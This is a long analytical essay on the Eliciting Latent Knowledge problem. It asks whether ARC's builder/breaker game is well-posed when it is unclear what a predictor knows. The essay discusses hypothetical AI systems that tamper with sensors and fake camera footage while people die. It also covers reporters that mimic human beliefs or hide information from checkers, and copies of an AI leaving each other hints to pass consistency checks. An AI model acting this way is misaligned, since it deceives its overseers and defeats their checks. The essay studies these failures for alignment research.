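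Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a small-scale example from arithmetic of how this could happen. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random smaller number *a* and passes *n* if *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A product of different primes always passes if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. When *n* is prime, this condition holds trivially because the only prime factor is *n* itself. For 561, it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

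In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show smiling people, a prime to people who are actually happy, and a Carmichael number to sensors that someone has tampered with. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test would predict the sensor readings correctly in both situations without computing anything that distinguished them. Passing is still strong evidence that a number is prime, since there are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. But a search for numbers that pass and also have some property that is rare among primes could keep finding Carmichael numbers, just as a search for plans that produce good footage can find ones that involve tampering.

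Alignment Research Center acknowledges that better tests do tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so the analogy depends on imagining that training finds the Fermat test and none of the better ones. Humans were in roughly that position until the 1970s. The post's author had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart, but gave only about a 20% chance that some true general principle would rule out such cases and thereby rule out sensor tampering.

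Alignment Research Center says such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the sensors are telling the truth, and could not answer honestly even if it wanted to. The same seems true of Shortcut, whose case looks more like ordinary ignorance than indeterminate knowledge. But the post warns against concluding that nothing has gone wrong. While "knowledge" remains so vague, people could excuse almost any failure by saying the AI didn't really know, and the owner has lost the diamond whether or not the AI knew.

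Ciphertext is easier to judge, even though the data contains the fact in encrypted form. Trying every key could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the predictor is like Demski's reader with the encrypted book. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view of encrypted text, which they expect could defeat an honest reporter as thoroughly as it could a human simulator.

A small change to Ciphertext makes it the hardest of the four. Suppose that the predictor contains the key and decrypts the log on every run, because the log helps it to forecast the footage. But its program is so scrambled, by what cryptographers call program obfuscation, that nobody can find the key or intercept the decrypted text without an impossible amount of computation. The forecast now depends on where the diamond is, so on Christiano's account the predictor knows that it is gone, and the breaker can argue that all three criteria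 about the loss hold. By Demski's test the predictor does not know, because no version of it that anyone could feasibly build from it would be able to report the fact. This is the reverse of Fragments, where the fact was easy to obtain but the forecast did not depend on it. The two players could agree on this entire description and still disagree about whether the predictor knew.

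## The argument that such counterexamples make the game ill-posed

Players who can't agree whether the predictor knew have no obvious way to finish their round. This suggests an argument that the game itself is ill-posed:

1. The builder's strategy must survive every test case that the breaker could conceive of.
2. In some conceivable test cases, it is indeterminate whether the predictor knows that the reporter's answer is wrong.
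3. In those cases, nothing in the rules settles who has won.
4. A game whose rules leave some plays without a settled winner is ill-posed.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. It is a reconstruction from points that different researchers have made or conceded, and some of them would reject its conclusion.

### Who accepts which premise

The first premise is ARC's worst-case rule. Demski agrees in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that any counterexample is fair in worst-case reasoning, however improbable. But he adds that the game can also be played with probabilities, so that the builder argues only that a strategy will probably work. Indeterminate knowledge would then have a limited effect. If clear failures had a total probability of 1% and undetermined cases 2%, the chance of failure would be between 1% and 3%, whatever "know" turned out to mean. A disputed case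 can settle whether a strategy fails only when a single counterexample is enough to defeat it.

Christiano comes close to granting the second premise. In his reply to Demski, he said the main way ELK itself isn't well defined is that it lacks a proper definition of knowledge, which he would love to fix. This is weaker than the premise, because a word can lack a definition and still apply clearly wherever it matters. People could recognise gold, for example, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But Christiano also expected to have to argue about complicated borderline cases someday, so he evidently thinks some exist.

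Christiano and colleagues would probably disagree with this conclusion. They suspect that many questions in alignment theory are "subtly mis-posed", but they make an exception for their own game. They say they very rarely face a confusing philosophical question about whether a counterexample defeats a strategy, because they work only with strategies and counterexamples that they believe they can make precise. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommends the game to newcomers for the similar reason that it calls for a single move and counter-move instead of progress on ill-defined goals. But these remarks describe how play usually goes, and a game could be ill-posed even if play hardly ever reached a position where that mattered.

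The fourth premise is true by the definition of "ill-posed" used here, but it leaves open how much harm an unsettled round does. Demski finds it more fruitful to treat the game as cooperative, with the two players working out which proposals work and each guarding against a different kind of mistake. On this view, a round without a winner can still be useful because it may show the players which word they need to define. Demski mentions "beliefs" among the terms that keep coming up in such games and seem to hold back progress.

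### Alien predictors and recognisable knowledge

The strongest support for the second premise is that two of ARC's assumptions are in tension. The breaker may choose a predictor that reasons as differently from a human as possible, but the game concerns only what the predictor knows, and humans have to be able to recognise that knowledge. Both assumptions can hold only if the predictor represents the world partly as we do. If nothing in the predictor corresponded to the diamond, the players could not tell the direct translator from the other reporters that fit the data, unless they already understood everything the predictor did.

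Even if part of a predictor tracks the diamond, it may be unclear what that part represents. Suppose a port official can locate a cargo ship either by radar or from the shipping company's files. Radar works because ships move continuously, so the ship's position an hour ago limits where it can be now. The files work because the company usually keeps to its schedule. The two methods agree on nearly every voyage, but if thieves tow the ship away, the files will still show it on its route. It is then unclear whether the files recorded where the ship was or where the company had promised it would be. Similarly, a predictor might track the diamond in familiar cases for reasons as different from ours as the files are from radar. If a thief then took the diamond, it would be unclear what the predictor's internal states meant.

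Christiano and colleagues discuss a closely related problem in connection with interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They say that ELK is hardest when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, especially when that function is more complex than the predictor itself. A reporter can then easily "make up" the structure that people are looking for. If the players found a huge formula that calculated the diamond's location from the predictor's internal states, they might disagree about whether the predictor or the formula had computed the location.

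The most extreme alien predictor would be a giant lookup table that stores the right footage for every possible input. One author raises this possibility in the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*. Ontology identification means matching a model's concepts to human ones. *Implications of automated ontology identification* excludes lookup tables by considering only predictors whose intermediate results come close enough to an answer to the question. The author calls this a strange requirement to place on a learning process but finds it hard to see how to avoid one like it.

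The breaker couldn't use the complete table anyway, because test cases have to be physically possible. For inputs of just 300 binary digits, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the breaker could use a predictor that is partly a table. Tracker, the invented predictor that follows the diamond down the chute, works out where everything is before it works out the picture. Suppose someone replaces its computation piece by piece with stored answers that lead straight from the commands to the picture. Tracker knows that the diamond is gone, and a predictor that only looks up pictures does not, but no single replacement seems to remove that knowledge.

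Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, every predictor in this series either knows or doesn't, so the second premise is false, though the players still couldn't tell who had won.

The game is only about what the predictor knows, which rules out plainly ignorant predictors. A builder might object that this restriction also rules out predictors whose knowledge is in doubt, but the players can't apply it to those predictors without first deciding whether they know. A precise definition of knowledge would settle these cases, but no one has one.

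### Three verdicts instead of two

The published exchange closest to this argument is also in the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*. The post considers methods that learn from cases humans can label and then answer harder ones. It requires a reporter trained this way never to say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to say "yes" correctly in at least one case beyond those it learned from. A reader questioned the assumption that there is a true boundary between "yes" and "no". A co-author replied that without a boundary there would be no fact of the matter about the questions, and asked how anyone could then guarantee safety.

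The reader answered that the true function does not have to cover every case. If something takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous", and a planner can still look for plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe.

That exchange was about whether the diamond is in the vault, not whether a predictor knows that it is. But the third premise extends the author's worry to knowledge. If there is no fact about what the predictor knew, there seems to be no fact about whether the strategy failed. The reader's answer also applies here, because a judge can have a third option.

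Let *v*(*s*, *c*) be the verdict on strategy *s* in test case *c*. The test case includes the question and the reporter that training could yield. There are three possible verdicts:

- *Fails*: the answer is plainly wrong and the predictor plainly knows better.
- *Does not fail*: the answer is acceptable, or the predictor plainly does not know better.
- *Undetermined*: the answer is plainly wrong, but even a full description of the case leaves open whether the predictor knows better.

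The builder clearly loses if the verdict is "fails" in at least one case, and clearly wins if it is "does not fail" in every case. The rules don't settle who wins when a strategy has no clear failures but some undetermined cases. Either of two additional rules would settle this. Under the *strict rule*, an undetermined case counts as a failure, so the builder wins only if *v*(*s*, *c*) is "does not fail" for every *c*. Under the *lenient rule*, it doesn't, so the builder wins as long as *v*(*s*, *c*) is never "fails".

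| Clear failures | Undetermined cases | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Any number | Builder loses | Builder loses |
| None | At least one | Builder loses | Builder wins |
| None | None | Builder wins | Builder wins |

Every row has a winner under each rule, so adding either one makes the third premise false, provided that it is definite which cases are undetermined.

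That may not be definite. Fragments, another of the invented predictors, had not inferred that the diamond had left the room but could have done so with a little more computation. To apply the lenient rule, the players need a limit on the extra computation below which Fragments clearly knows, and to apply the strict rule, they need one above which it clearly doesn't. Nobody has proposed either limit.

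*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives an example of how hard such lines are to draw. If a machine turned the diamond into its exact mirror image, atom by atom, the result would still plainly be a diamond in the vault. A dog mirrored in the same way would look perfectly healthy but would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A reporter should therefore answer the question about the diamond but perhaps decline to say whether the dog is healthy. The post argues that a system would have to understand what people value in diamonds and in dogs to know when to decline. Its example is about unclear questions, but a judge who had to separate clear from unclear knowledge might need similar guidance about why the difference matters.

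In the model, unclear knowledge also affects the two players differently. The breaker needs only one clear failure to win, whatever the verdicts in other cases. The builder needs a good verdict in every case, so a single undetermined verdict can put a win in doubt.

So a builder whose strategy fails on the swapped diamond can't save it by pointing out that knowledge is a vague concept. Christiano and colleagues say that the approaches known when they wrote "just unambiguously fail", so those approaches lose under both rules. Indeterminate knowledge affects a result only when a strategy has no clear failures left.

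The breaker's case is weaker when the claim is that *no* strategy can win, because proving that requires a counterexample to every possible strategy, including any that have no clear failures. Christiano told Demski that arguments for the impossibility of ELK very often involve cases where it isn't really clear whether the model knows. Such an argument might succeed under the strict rule but fail under the lenient one.

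### What each rule would cost

The strict rule could make the game impossible to win for reasons unrelated to honesty. In the scrambled version of Ciphertext, the predictor uses the arm's decrypted log, although nobody can feasibly extract the text. Suppose two runs have the same footage, but the log records in one that the diamond went down the chute and in the other that it is still behind the cabinet. By assumption, no feasible reporter can tell the runs apart, so a "yes" or "no" answer will be no better than a guess. Because it is disputable whether the predictor knows where the diamond is, a wrong guess defeats the builder under the strict rule, even though the reporter concealed nothing that it could have found.

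ARC's problem statement allows changes to how the whole model is trained, so the builder could avoid this case with a strategy that never produces scrambled programs. But the builder would need an argument that the strategy never produces them, and the breaker could look for another undetermined case.

In his exchange with Demski, Christiano said that if someone found a case no strategy could handle, he would want to refine the statement of the problem rather than quietly narrow it to the cases that might be solvable. At the time, he knew of no case that seemed impossible.

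The lenient rule has the opposite problem, because a dangerous strategy could win. Suppose a strategy yields a reporter that is honest in every clear case but answers "yes, the diamond is in the room" whenever the predictor resembles Fragments and the diamond has gone down the chute. Plans that lead to such thefts might be a tiny share of all possible plans, but the SmartVault searches for plans that produce good footage and reassuring answers, so it could still find one. The owner would then lose the diamond even though the builder had won the game.

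*Is ELK enough?* describes another predictor that could cause this problem. A plan puts the AI into a simulation, after which its sensors show only simulated events. A "lazy" predictor might then reuse the variable that recorded the real diamond to record the simulated one. Its forecasts would stay accurate, but the variable would no longer show where the real diamond was. The post claims only that such a predictor is possible and somewhat more efficient than one that tracks both diamonds, not that it is likely.

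The post suggests asking instead whether the AI is in a simulation or whether someone has tampered with the sensors. Reusing the variable is safe only if the predictor knows that it won't leave the simulation, so the predictor should be able to answer. That would make a doubtful case clear. The danger under the lenient rule comes from cases where no such question is available or nobody thinks to ask it.

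ARC's wording implies the lenient rule, because its success condition forbids only answers that the model "unambiguously" knows to be worse.

Christiano and colleagues count uncertainty about which reporter the training will produce against the builder. The mere possibility of a human simulator was enough to defeat the baseline strategy. Yet they give the builder the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear what the predictor knows, because honest answers in clear cases may be enough for safety. That choice makes the game less of a worst-case test than the first premise suggests.

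The lenient rule can also let a strategy win that would have lost under either of two reasonable definitions of knowledge. Suppose the strategy's reporter wrongly says "yes" with both Fragments and the scrambled Ciphertext. If knowing a fact means being able to obtain it easily, Fragments knew and the strategy failed there. If knowing a fact means using it, the scrambled Ciphertext predictor knew and the strategy failed there instead. Each case is undetermined when judged separately, so the builder wins under the lenient rule. The builder could reply that knowledge requires both use and easy access, in which case neither predictor knew. The breaker would then have to show that this definition is too demanding.

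## Deciding disputed cases by human judgment

ARC has a rule for deciding who has won a disputed round, contrary to the argument's third premise. Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone to define their problem formally before someone solves it, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They admit that this is unsatisfying.

Human judges can therefore end a disputed round by ruling on it. Whether this makes the game well-posed depends on what their ruling does. If a predictor counts as knowing whenever the judges say so, every round has a winner, but the judges can never be mistaken and the game measures only their opinion. If the judges are instead trying to find out whether the predictor knows, they can be mistaken, but they have no correct answer to find where knowledge is indeterminate. Christiano and colleagues must have the second kind of judging in mind, since they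 expect a builder who disagrees to argue that the model didn't really know, which would be pointless if the ruling itself determined what the model knew.

### How a dispute proceeds

A round usually starts from a rough idea, such as training only on labels that people are confident about. This idea could become many strategies, and the breaker first tries to defeat them all at once. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker a narrower target. When the breaker describes a bad reporter, the builder can often revise the desired reporter, sometimes by borrowing an idea from the bad one. The builder looks for a new strategy only when these revisions no longer help.

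Asking for more detail or finding an inconsistency in the breaker's story can end a dispute about knowledge before anyone has to define knowledge. The players need someone to judge what counts as knowledge only if the builder accepts the story but argues that the predictor did not really know. Both players must be able to make their ideas precise on request, but they rarely make them fully precise, because Christiano and colleagues usually feel they know who will win long before then.

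The comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 announcement of a contest for new strategies, include an example of a request for detail. One strategy in ARC's report penalises reporters for depending on "downstream" parts of the predictor, which are results it computes late, such as the forecast footage. The breaker answered with a reporter that says "the diamond is in the room" as soon as it finds a good argument that people won't be confident the diamond is missing. A reader questioned this counterexample, and the person who replied conceded that the report had never given a case in which this shortcut would help the reporter in training.

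The reply then supplied one. Suppose that whenever the diamond is in the room at one moment, at the next moment either it is still there or something so confusing has happened that people can't tell. People label only the cases they are sure about, so the confusing ones never enter the training data. A reporter that has found the diamond at the first moment can then say "yes" about the next moment without looking further downstream. The reader had asked about something anyone could check, and the reply answered the question without ruling on what the predictor knew.

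### The comparison with an informal proof

For Christiano and colleagues, the game serves much the same purpose as proof in theoretical subjects and experiment in empirical ones, so they compare a vague counterexample to an informal proof. A mathematician who doubts a step in a proof can ask to see it in smaller steps. In principle, these requests end in a formal proof, which a computer can check because every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Mathematicians seldom write out a formal proof, but they know what would count as one.

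Parts of a counterexample work in the same way. In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers a method for detecting whether an AI has tampered with the sensors. A second AI looks for actions that would expose the tampering, but it could also tamper too and present the result as evidence. The method therefore treats a situation as suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes a problem, in the hope that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

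Christiano's counterexample supposes that undoing 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering takes *N* steps. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10, so the method catches it. An attempt of 1,100 steps takes 100 to undo, which he says is longer than tampering from scratch. This is a mistake, since the simple attempt takes 200 steps. A longer attempt repairs the counterexample. Undoing 3,100 steps of tampering takes 300 steps, which is more than 200, so the worst tampering looks less suspicious than no tampering at all. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can find and correct the mistake.

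The comparison fails at the breaker's last step. A breaker can expand a story about a predictor into a complete program, and the players can check every line. But they have no agreed rule for inferring from the program that the predictor knew, and adding detail gives them more facts without supplying that rule.

Mathematicians in the early eighteenth century had a similar problem. They disagreed about the sum of the infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which Leibniz took to be ½. They agreed on every term, so writing out more terms could not settle the dispute. They needed a definition of the sum of an infinite series, and under the definition that later became standard, this series has no sum. But mathematicians did a great deal of good work before they had that definition, and everyone could agree that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1. Christiano and colleagues hope to make progress in the same way,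 by working on cases where nobody needs a definition of knowledge.

### A counterexample written as a program

Their most precise case is set in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. In this example the grid is the entire physical world.

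The predictor uses these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the totals with five kinds of object, A to E, and two catch-all categories, Active and Stable. Objects of kind D have size 5 and move diagonally. Active matter grows and shrinks at random. It turns Stable on 10% of steps and emits a D on 2%.

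The object the humans call a D is a glider, a pattern of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for the object in the question, then adds the probabilities of all the histories that contain this pattern at the right place and time. The human simulator takes only the totals from the predictor and works out what a human would conclude.

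Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that after a burst of activity the total in one block settles at 5, and someone asks whether the block contains a D at step 30. Both a glider and a "boat", a pattern of five cells that never changes, would produce this total. A glider in the middle of the block would take about 2,000 steps to reach the edge, so a short run of totals would be the same for both. The humans saw the burst only as Active matter, which turns Stable more often than it emits a D, so they give a D a probability of 0.1 and a Stable clump 0.9. The predictor can work out which arrangements of cells would have produced the exact totals during the burst, and three possibilities remain.

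| History of the cells | Predictor's probability | Does it contain a D at step 30? |
|---|---|---|
| A glider moves north-east | 0.6 | Yes |
| A glider moves south-east | 0.3 | Yes |
| A boat stays where it is | 0.1 | No |

The direct translator answers 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The human simulator answers 0.1, because all three histories produce the same totals.

Answering 0.1 is worse than answering 0.9 by the predictor's own probabilities. Let the penalty for answering *p* be −ln *p* if a D is there and −ln(1 − *p*) if it isn't. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 2.08, for answering 0.1, and about 0.33 for answering 0.9.

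Christiano and colleagues can also explain why training might produce the human simulator here. The direct translator must store and match every cell in an object's pattern, so its size and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The humans' description of how an object behaves grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler and faster, so penalties on complexity or computation could favour it.

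The players can therefore settle this round by calculation, but only because Christiano and colleagues have stipulated the two facts that people would otherwise dispute. The first is which cell patterns correspond to the humans' objects. In their program, the function that translates an object into cells contains only a comment describing what it returns. The second is that the predictor's beliefs are its probabilities for the histories of the grid.

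Without either stipulation, the players would need a judge again. One sample question in the appendix is whether a certain cell is Active at step 58. Active matter has no fixed size or shape, so someone would have to decide which of an enormous number of patterns belong to it. The predictor might also work like some fast Game of Life programs, which store the results for patterns they have already processed and use them to skip many steps. If it went straight from step 0 to step 64, both players could read the whole program and still disagree about whether it knew there was a glider at step 30, just as they might disagree about Fragments, the invented predictor that never finished working out where the diamond went.

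### Verdicts in the 2022 prize contest

ARC's contest gave its judges many more cases to decide. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. A proposal could earn a prize without winning the game, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had already listed and the breaker would need a new one.

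The post sorts the proposals into families and gives a counterexample or objection to each. Four of the verdicts show the kinds of reasons that mattered.

| Proposal | Counterexample | Reason for the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state | It uses the state as a source of randomness to pick a world that fits the footage | ARC had already listed this counterexample | Honorable mention for the best |
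| Reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI | It hides information for the second AI in its phrasing | Such hidden channels almost always exist | Honorable mention |
| The same, with limits on phrasing and checks for consistency | It hides information in details that the footage leaves open | The breaker needs a substantial extra assumption | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version records what a human would believe | The counterexample may take too much computation | Prize |

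The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it harder to judge proposals that penalise a reporter for looking at many parts of the predictor but let it choose which parts. A reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe using fewer parts than it needs to determine the truth. ARC considered this counterexample identical in structure to one on its list, though technically different, and found it a little ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of them had other features that required a more complex counterexample, so the question seldom mattered.

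These verdicts depended on whether training could produce a bad reporter, and on how much the breaker had to assume to get one. No verdict in the post depended on whether the predictor knew better. The families cover about 90% of the submissions, so the rest may include exceptions.

But such disputes were unlikely to arise in the contest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) required every proposal to work in a situation where the predictor correctly anticipates tampering that looks innocent to humans. According to one reply in the comments on the rules, ARC always considers cases where the model does "know" whether the diamond is in the room. A contestant would therefore have gained nothing by arguing that the predictor was ignorant.

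One family of strategies came close to raising the problem anyway. These strategies train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, in the hope that each honest reporter will need only a small change to become the next. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting and averages it with the old one. In the Game of Life, it might begin to reason about whole gliders as well as individual cells. ARC treats the honest reporter for this predictor as a pair of translators, one for each way of predicting. The strategies fail because adding a human simulator for the new part can be easier than adding a second translator. ARC did not have to decide what the predictor knows when its two parts disagree, although people might differ about that case.

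Christiano's earlier replies to proposals didn't depend on what the model knew either. He claimed only that the failures he described were possible, and left the builder to show that they weren't. In one proposal, people would install sensors at random and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. They could then ask the model what other sensors would have shown. Christiano objected that it isn't clear what an uninstalled sensor "would have shown". The AI might look for sensors and tamper with any it finds. It would then have tampered with this one too, so the tampered reading may be the correct prediction.

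Christiano did not have to decide which reading was correct, because the builder had to rule out the bad possibility and hadn't. A burden of proof can let a judge reach a verdict without answering the unclear question. The strict and lenient rules would do the same for unclear knowledge.

### Judges who also play

The people who judge the game often also play it. In ordinary research, one person may play both sides and then decide who won. In the contest, ARC supplied both the counterexamples and the verdicts, and at one stage Mark Xu was handling all the reviews. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports one precaution. Holden Karnofsky couldn't receive a prize for his proposals because he sat on ARC's board, but this rule didn't change how proposals were judged.

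An exchange in the comments on the contest rules shows how much a judge can decide by setting the terms. A reader proposed training the reporter against a series of evaluators, from easily fooled ones up to human level, and punishing it whenever it deceived one. The reply was that the reporter might learn to imitate the strongest evaluator instead of telling the truth. The reader asked how it could imitate an evaluator whose labels it had never seen. The answer was that in the worst-case game, the breaker can say that training happens to find this ability more easily than honest translation. The reader cheerfully accepted this, writing, "It's your game, you get to make the rules".

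ARC also chooses which valid counterexamples to set aside. Another reader suggested that a very capable AI could pass any consistency check by leaving hints for other copies of itself. The reply said that in the worst case this does defeat every proposal in ARC's report, but that a proposal with no other known weakness would still earn the top prize. It called the choice of which counterexamples to tackle first a "complicated aesthetic judgment".

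The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that, in awarding the contest's prizes, it made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. But a misjudged prize doesn't mean that a strategy won the game when it should have lost.

A judge who also plays might be biased in either direction. Someone hoping for a solution might excuse a failure, while someone proud of a counterexample might overrate it. This bias does less harm when outsiders can check the reasoning, as one reader did by questioning the counterexample about downstream parts. But outsiders can't check an intuition about knowledge in the same way. ARC could ask several people who hadn't played to rule separately on the same written case. If they disagreed, that would be a warning that the case is unclear, although they might agree only because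 they shared a prejudice.

Judges' intuitions are also likely to be least reliable where the game needs them most. People learn to use the word "know" from other people, who can usually state the facts that guide them, but an alien predictor may not be able to do this. In ARC's defence, a commenter on the contest rules reasonably argues that although it is always subtle to say what a model knows, a more capable model definitely knows more, so clear failures are easier to find. This helps a breaker who is looking for a clear counterexample, but it is less help to a judge assessing a strategy that has survived all of those.

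Even the cases that seem clear may not be, according to another comment on the rules. ARC's test for understanding a question is whether a model can predict people's answers to hypothetical questions. The commenter objected that a model can pass merely by knowing how people talk. If people are told that someone has hacked the camera and the diamond is in a robber's pocket, they will say the diamond isn't in the room. A model could predict this from the fact that people accept what they are told, without relating the words to anything it believes about real diamonds.

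If the objection is right, passing ARC's test is not enough to show understanding, and the breaker needs something more even in the swapped-diamond case. In that case, the breaker can supply it by specifying that the predictor connects people's words to the variables that track the diamond down the chute. With an alien predictor, it may be unclear what the words should connect to.

Christiano and colleagues report that confusing philosophical disputes very rarely arise. There is no reason to doubt this as a description of their own work, but it is limited evidence about the cases they hadn't yet needed to examine. Every strategy they had considered failed in a clear case, so they would have seen few disputes about knowledge even if such disputes were common among those unexamined cases.

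## Counting only the clear cases

Christiano and colleagues let the breaker choose any predictor that could exist, but they limit which of the reporter's wrong answers count against the builder. The argument that the game is ill-posed assumes a stricter requirement, that a strategy must survive every conceivable test case.

### What narrow elicitation asks for

Christiano and colleagues call their goal *narrow elicitation*. They want answers to questions that already mean something to the human, and only when anyone who knew the relevant facts would find one answer clearly right. The person asking does not have to know those facts.

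The goal leaves out questions that depend on the definition of a word, ideas the human would first have to learn, and important events the human has no way of asking about. Christiano and colleagues would let an AI attribute such an event to chance, or to something beyond the human's understanding.

They care most about why things look normal. Suppose a powerful AI looks after people, and the cameras show them living ordinary lives. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs and working cameras recorded the result. But the cameras might be pointing at a moving picture, the people on screen might be automata or unhappy actors, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. The reporter only has to avoid giving the ordinary explanation when it is false. It doesn't have to explain which of these alternatives happened.

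The success condition, not this goal, limits what the predictor must know, because it forbids only answers that the model unambiguously knows to be worse. The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement combines the two limits, describing the target as questions "where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model".

With both limits in place, a strategy has to survive only the test cases in which the answer is clearly wrong and the predictor clearly knows better. This is the lenient rule, under which a case of indeterminate knowledge can never defeat a builder. ARC has three reasons for narrowing the game, but not all of them support narrowing it this far.

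### Method, safety and a forecast

The simplest reason for counting only the clear cases is to deal with them first. Christiano and colleagues think researchers with a new strategy should look for a case where it unambiguously does the wrong thing. They would start this way even if they eventually had to solve a more ambitious problem, and they advise most readers to focus on this motivation. It is hard to fault, because while a strategy still fails on the swapped diamond, nobody gains much by arguing about Fragments, the invented predictor that stopped one step short of working out where the diamond went.

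But advice about where to begin doesn't settle who has won once no clear failures remain. Christiano and colleagues imagine a strategy that sometimes makes people say "well maybe that's a mistake, we're not sure", but never that it definitely failed. They call reaching it a very promising step, which is a weaker claim than calling it a solution.

Their argument from safety would justify stopping there. They see a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Judging whether people are safe shouldn't involve borderline cases as long as the world is going well, because "something has already gone wrong" by the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy.

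Counting only the clear cases works better for "alive" than for "happy". In an ordinary week, many people are neither clearly happy nor clearly unhappy, and a planner that rejected every future containing such a person would have none left to choose. The argument needs a lower standard, such as whether people are alive, fed and free to leave, which ordinary life meets by a wide margin.

The remaining reason is Christiano's forecast. He told Demski that people would have to argue about border cases someday, but only after a lot of progress, which he suspected would mostly resolve the ambiguity. He may be right, because a strategy that worked in every clear case might need some way to separate what a predictor uses from what it merely contains, and that could teach people a good deal about knowledge.

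Progress can also create borderline cases. Doctors could once treat a permanently stopped heart as the mark of death. From the 1950s, ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether a new kind of patient was dead. New training methods might similarly produce predictors whose knowledge is harder to classify than that of any predictor described so far. Demski hoped to work in the other direction, from a definition of knowledge to a strategy, though he admitted that an imperfect definition would still leave borderline cases. Christiano agreed that this was possible and a good reason to look for a definition.

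### Plain deaths and doubtful knowledge

The argument from safety covers only ambiguous facts, but the lenient rule also excuses wrong answers about clear facts when it is doubtful that the predictor knows them.

Suppose an AI runs an underground shelter with fifty residents, and the owner watches through a camera. Under one plan, the AI moves the residents into a storage tunnel, seals it, and plays old recordings of them on a screen in front of the camera. The predictor resembles Fragments. It has computed the size of the tunnel and how much air fifty people breathe, but it never combines the two, because the footage doesn't depend on what happens inside the tunnel. The residents suffocate, but when the owner asks whether they are alive, the reporter outputs "yes".

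These people are unambiguously either alive or dead. People could dispute whether the predictor knew which, but the owner, who has just heard that everyone is fine, gets no warning from that dispute.

Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that the owner can ask why the footage looks normal. The predictor plainly knows about the screen, since its forecast depends on the recordings. A reporter that is honest in clear cases will therefore say that the camera is not showing the residents, and the owner can reject the plan without learning that anyone would die. They also point out that a faked scene could look like almost anything, and looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. A predictor that forecasts the normal-looking footage has usually accounted for that work.

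For some predictors, a better question may get an answer that is just as doubtful. Shortcut predicts pictures directly from commands without computing where anything is, so it may have no clear knowledge of the screen either. The scrambled version of Ciphertext uses the truth to make its forecasts, but nobody can feasibly extract that truth.

#### Malign use and malign negligence

The best defence of the lenient rule here comes from a distinction in Demski's post on levels of knowledge. In *malign use* of latent knowledge, an AI relies on something humans don't know to carry out a plan that scores well but serves them badly. In Demski's example, the vault's AI launches itself into space with the diamond. The sensors show nothing unusual and the building looks normal from outside, but anyone who went in would find it empty. In *malign negligence*, the AI fails to act on what it knows. A burglar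 fools the sensors and takes the diamond. The AI understands this but does nothing, because its reward is unaffected.

Demski considers malign use more worrying than negligence. It also seems more likely to produce a clear case, because a system whose plan relies on a hidden fact is using that fact, and use is good evidence of knowledge. Doubtful knowledge would then occur mainly in cases of negligence. Such harms should be fairly rare, because nothing in the system steers towards them.

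The shelter fits this defence. Demski says, roughly, that a plan relies on a fact if the AI would have acted differently had the fact been different. With an air vent in the tunnel, the residents would have lived, but the footage would have been the same and the AI would have chosen the same plan, so their deaths played no part in the choice.

The scrambled Ciphertext fits it badly. The forecast depends on the decrypted log, so the choice of plan can depend on it too, and that would be malign use. Yet whether the predictor knows is still disputable. Demski conjectured that any fact a plan relies on is fairly easy to extract. If true, this would rule the case out.

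#### What a search does with disputed cases

Even in cases of negligence, a search over plans can favour a harm that nothing in the system represents. A reporter that is honest in clear cases rules out the plans in which the predictor plainly knows that the diamond will be lost, but not necessarily the disputed ones. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar effect in a footnote. The SmartVault might tamper in one particular way because only that way gets a bad reporter to say that the diamond is still in the room.

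How much this matters depends on how many safe plans there are. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one plan in a billion loses the diamond in a disputed way but still gets a "yes" from the reporter. Suppose also that these plans score as well as the plans that protect the diamond, and that the search picks at random among the top-scoring plans.

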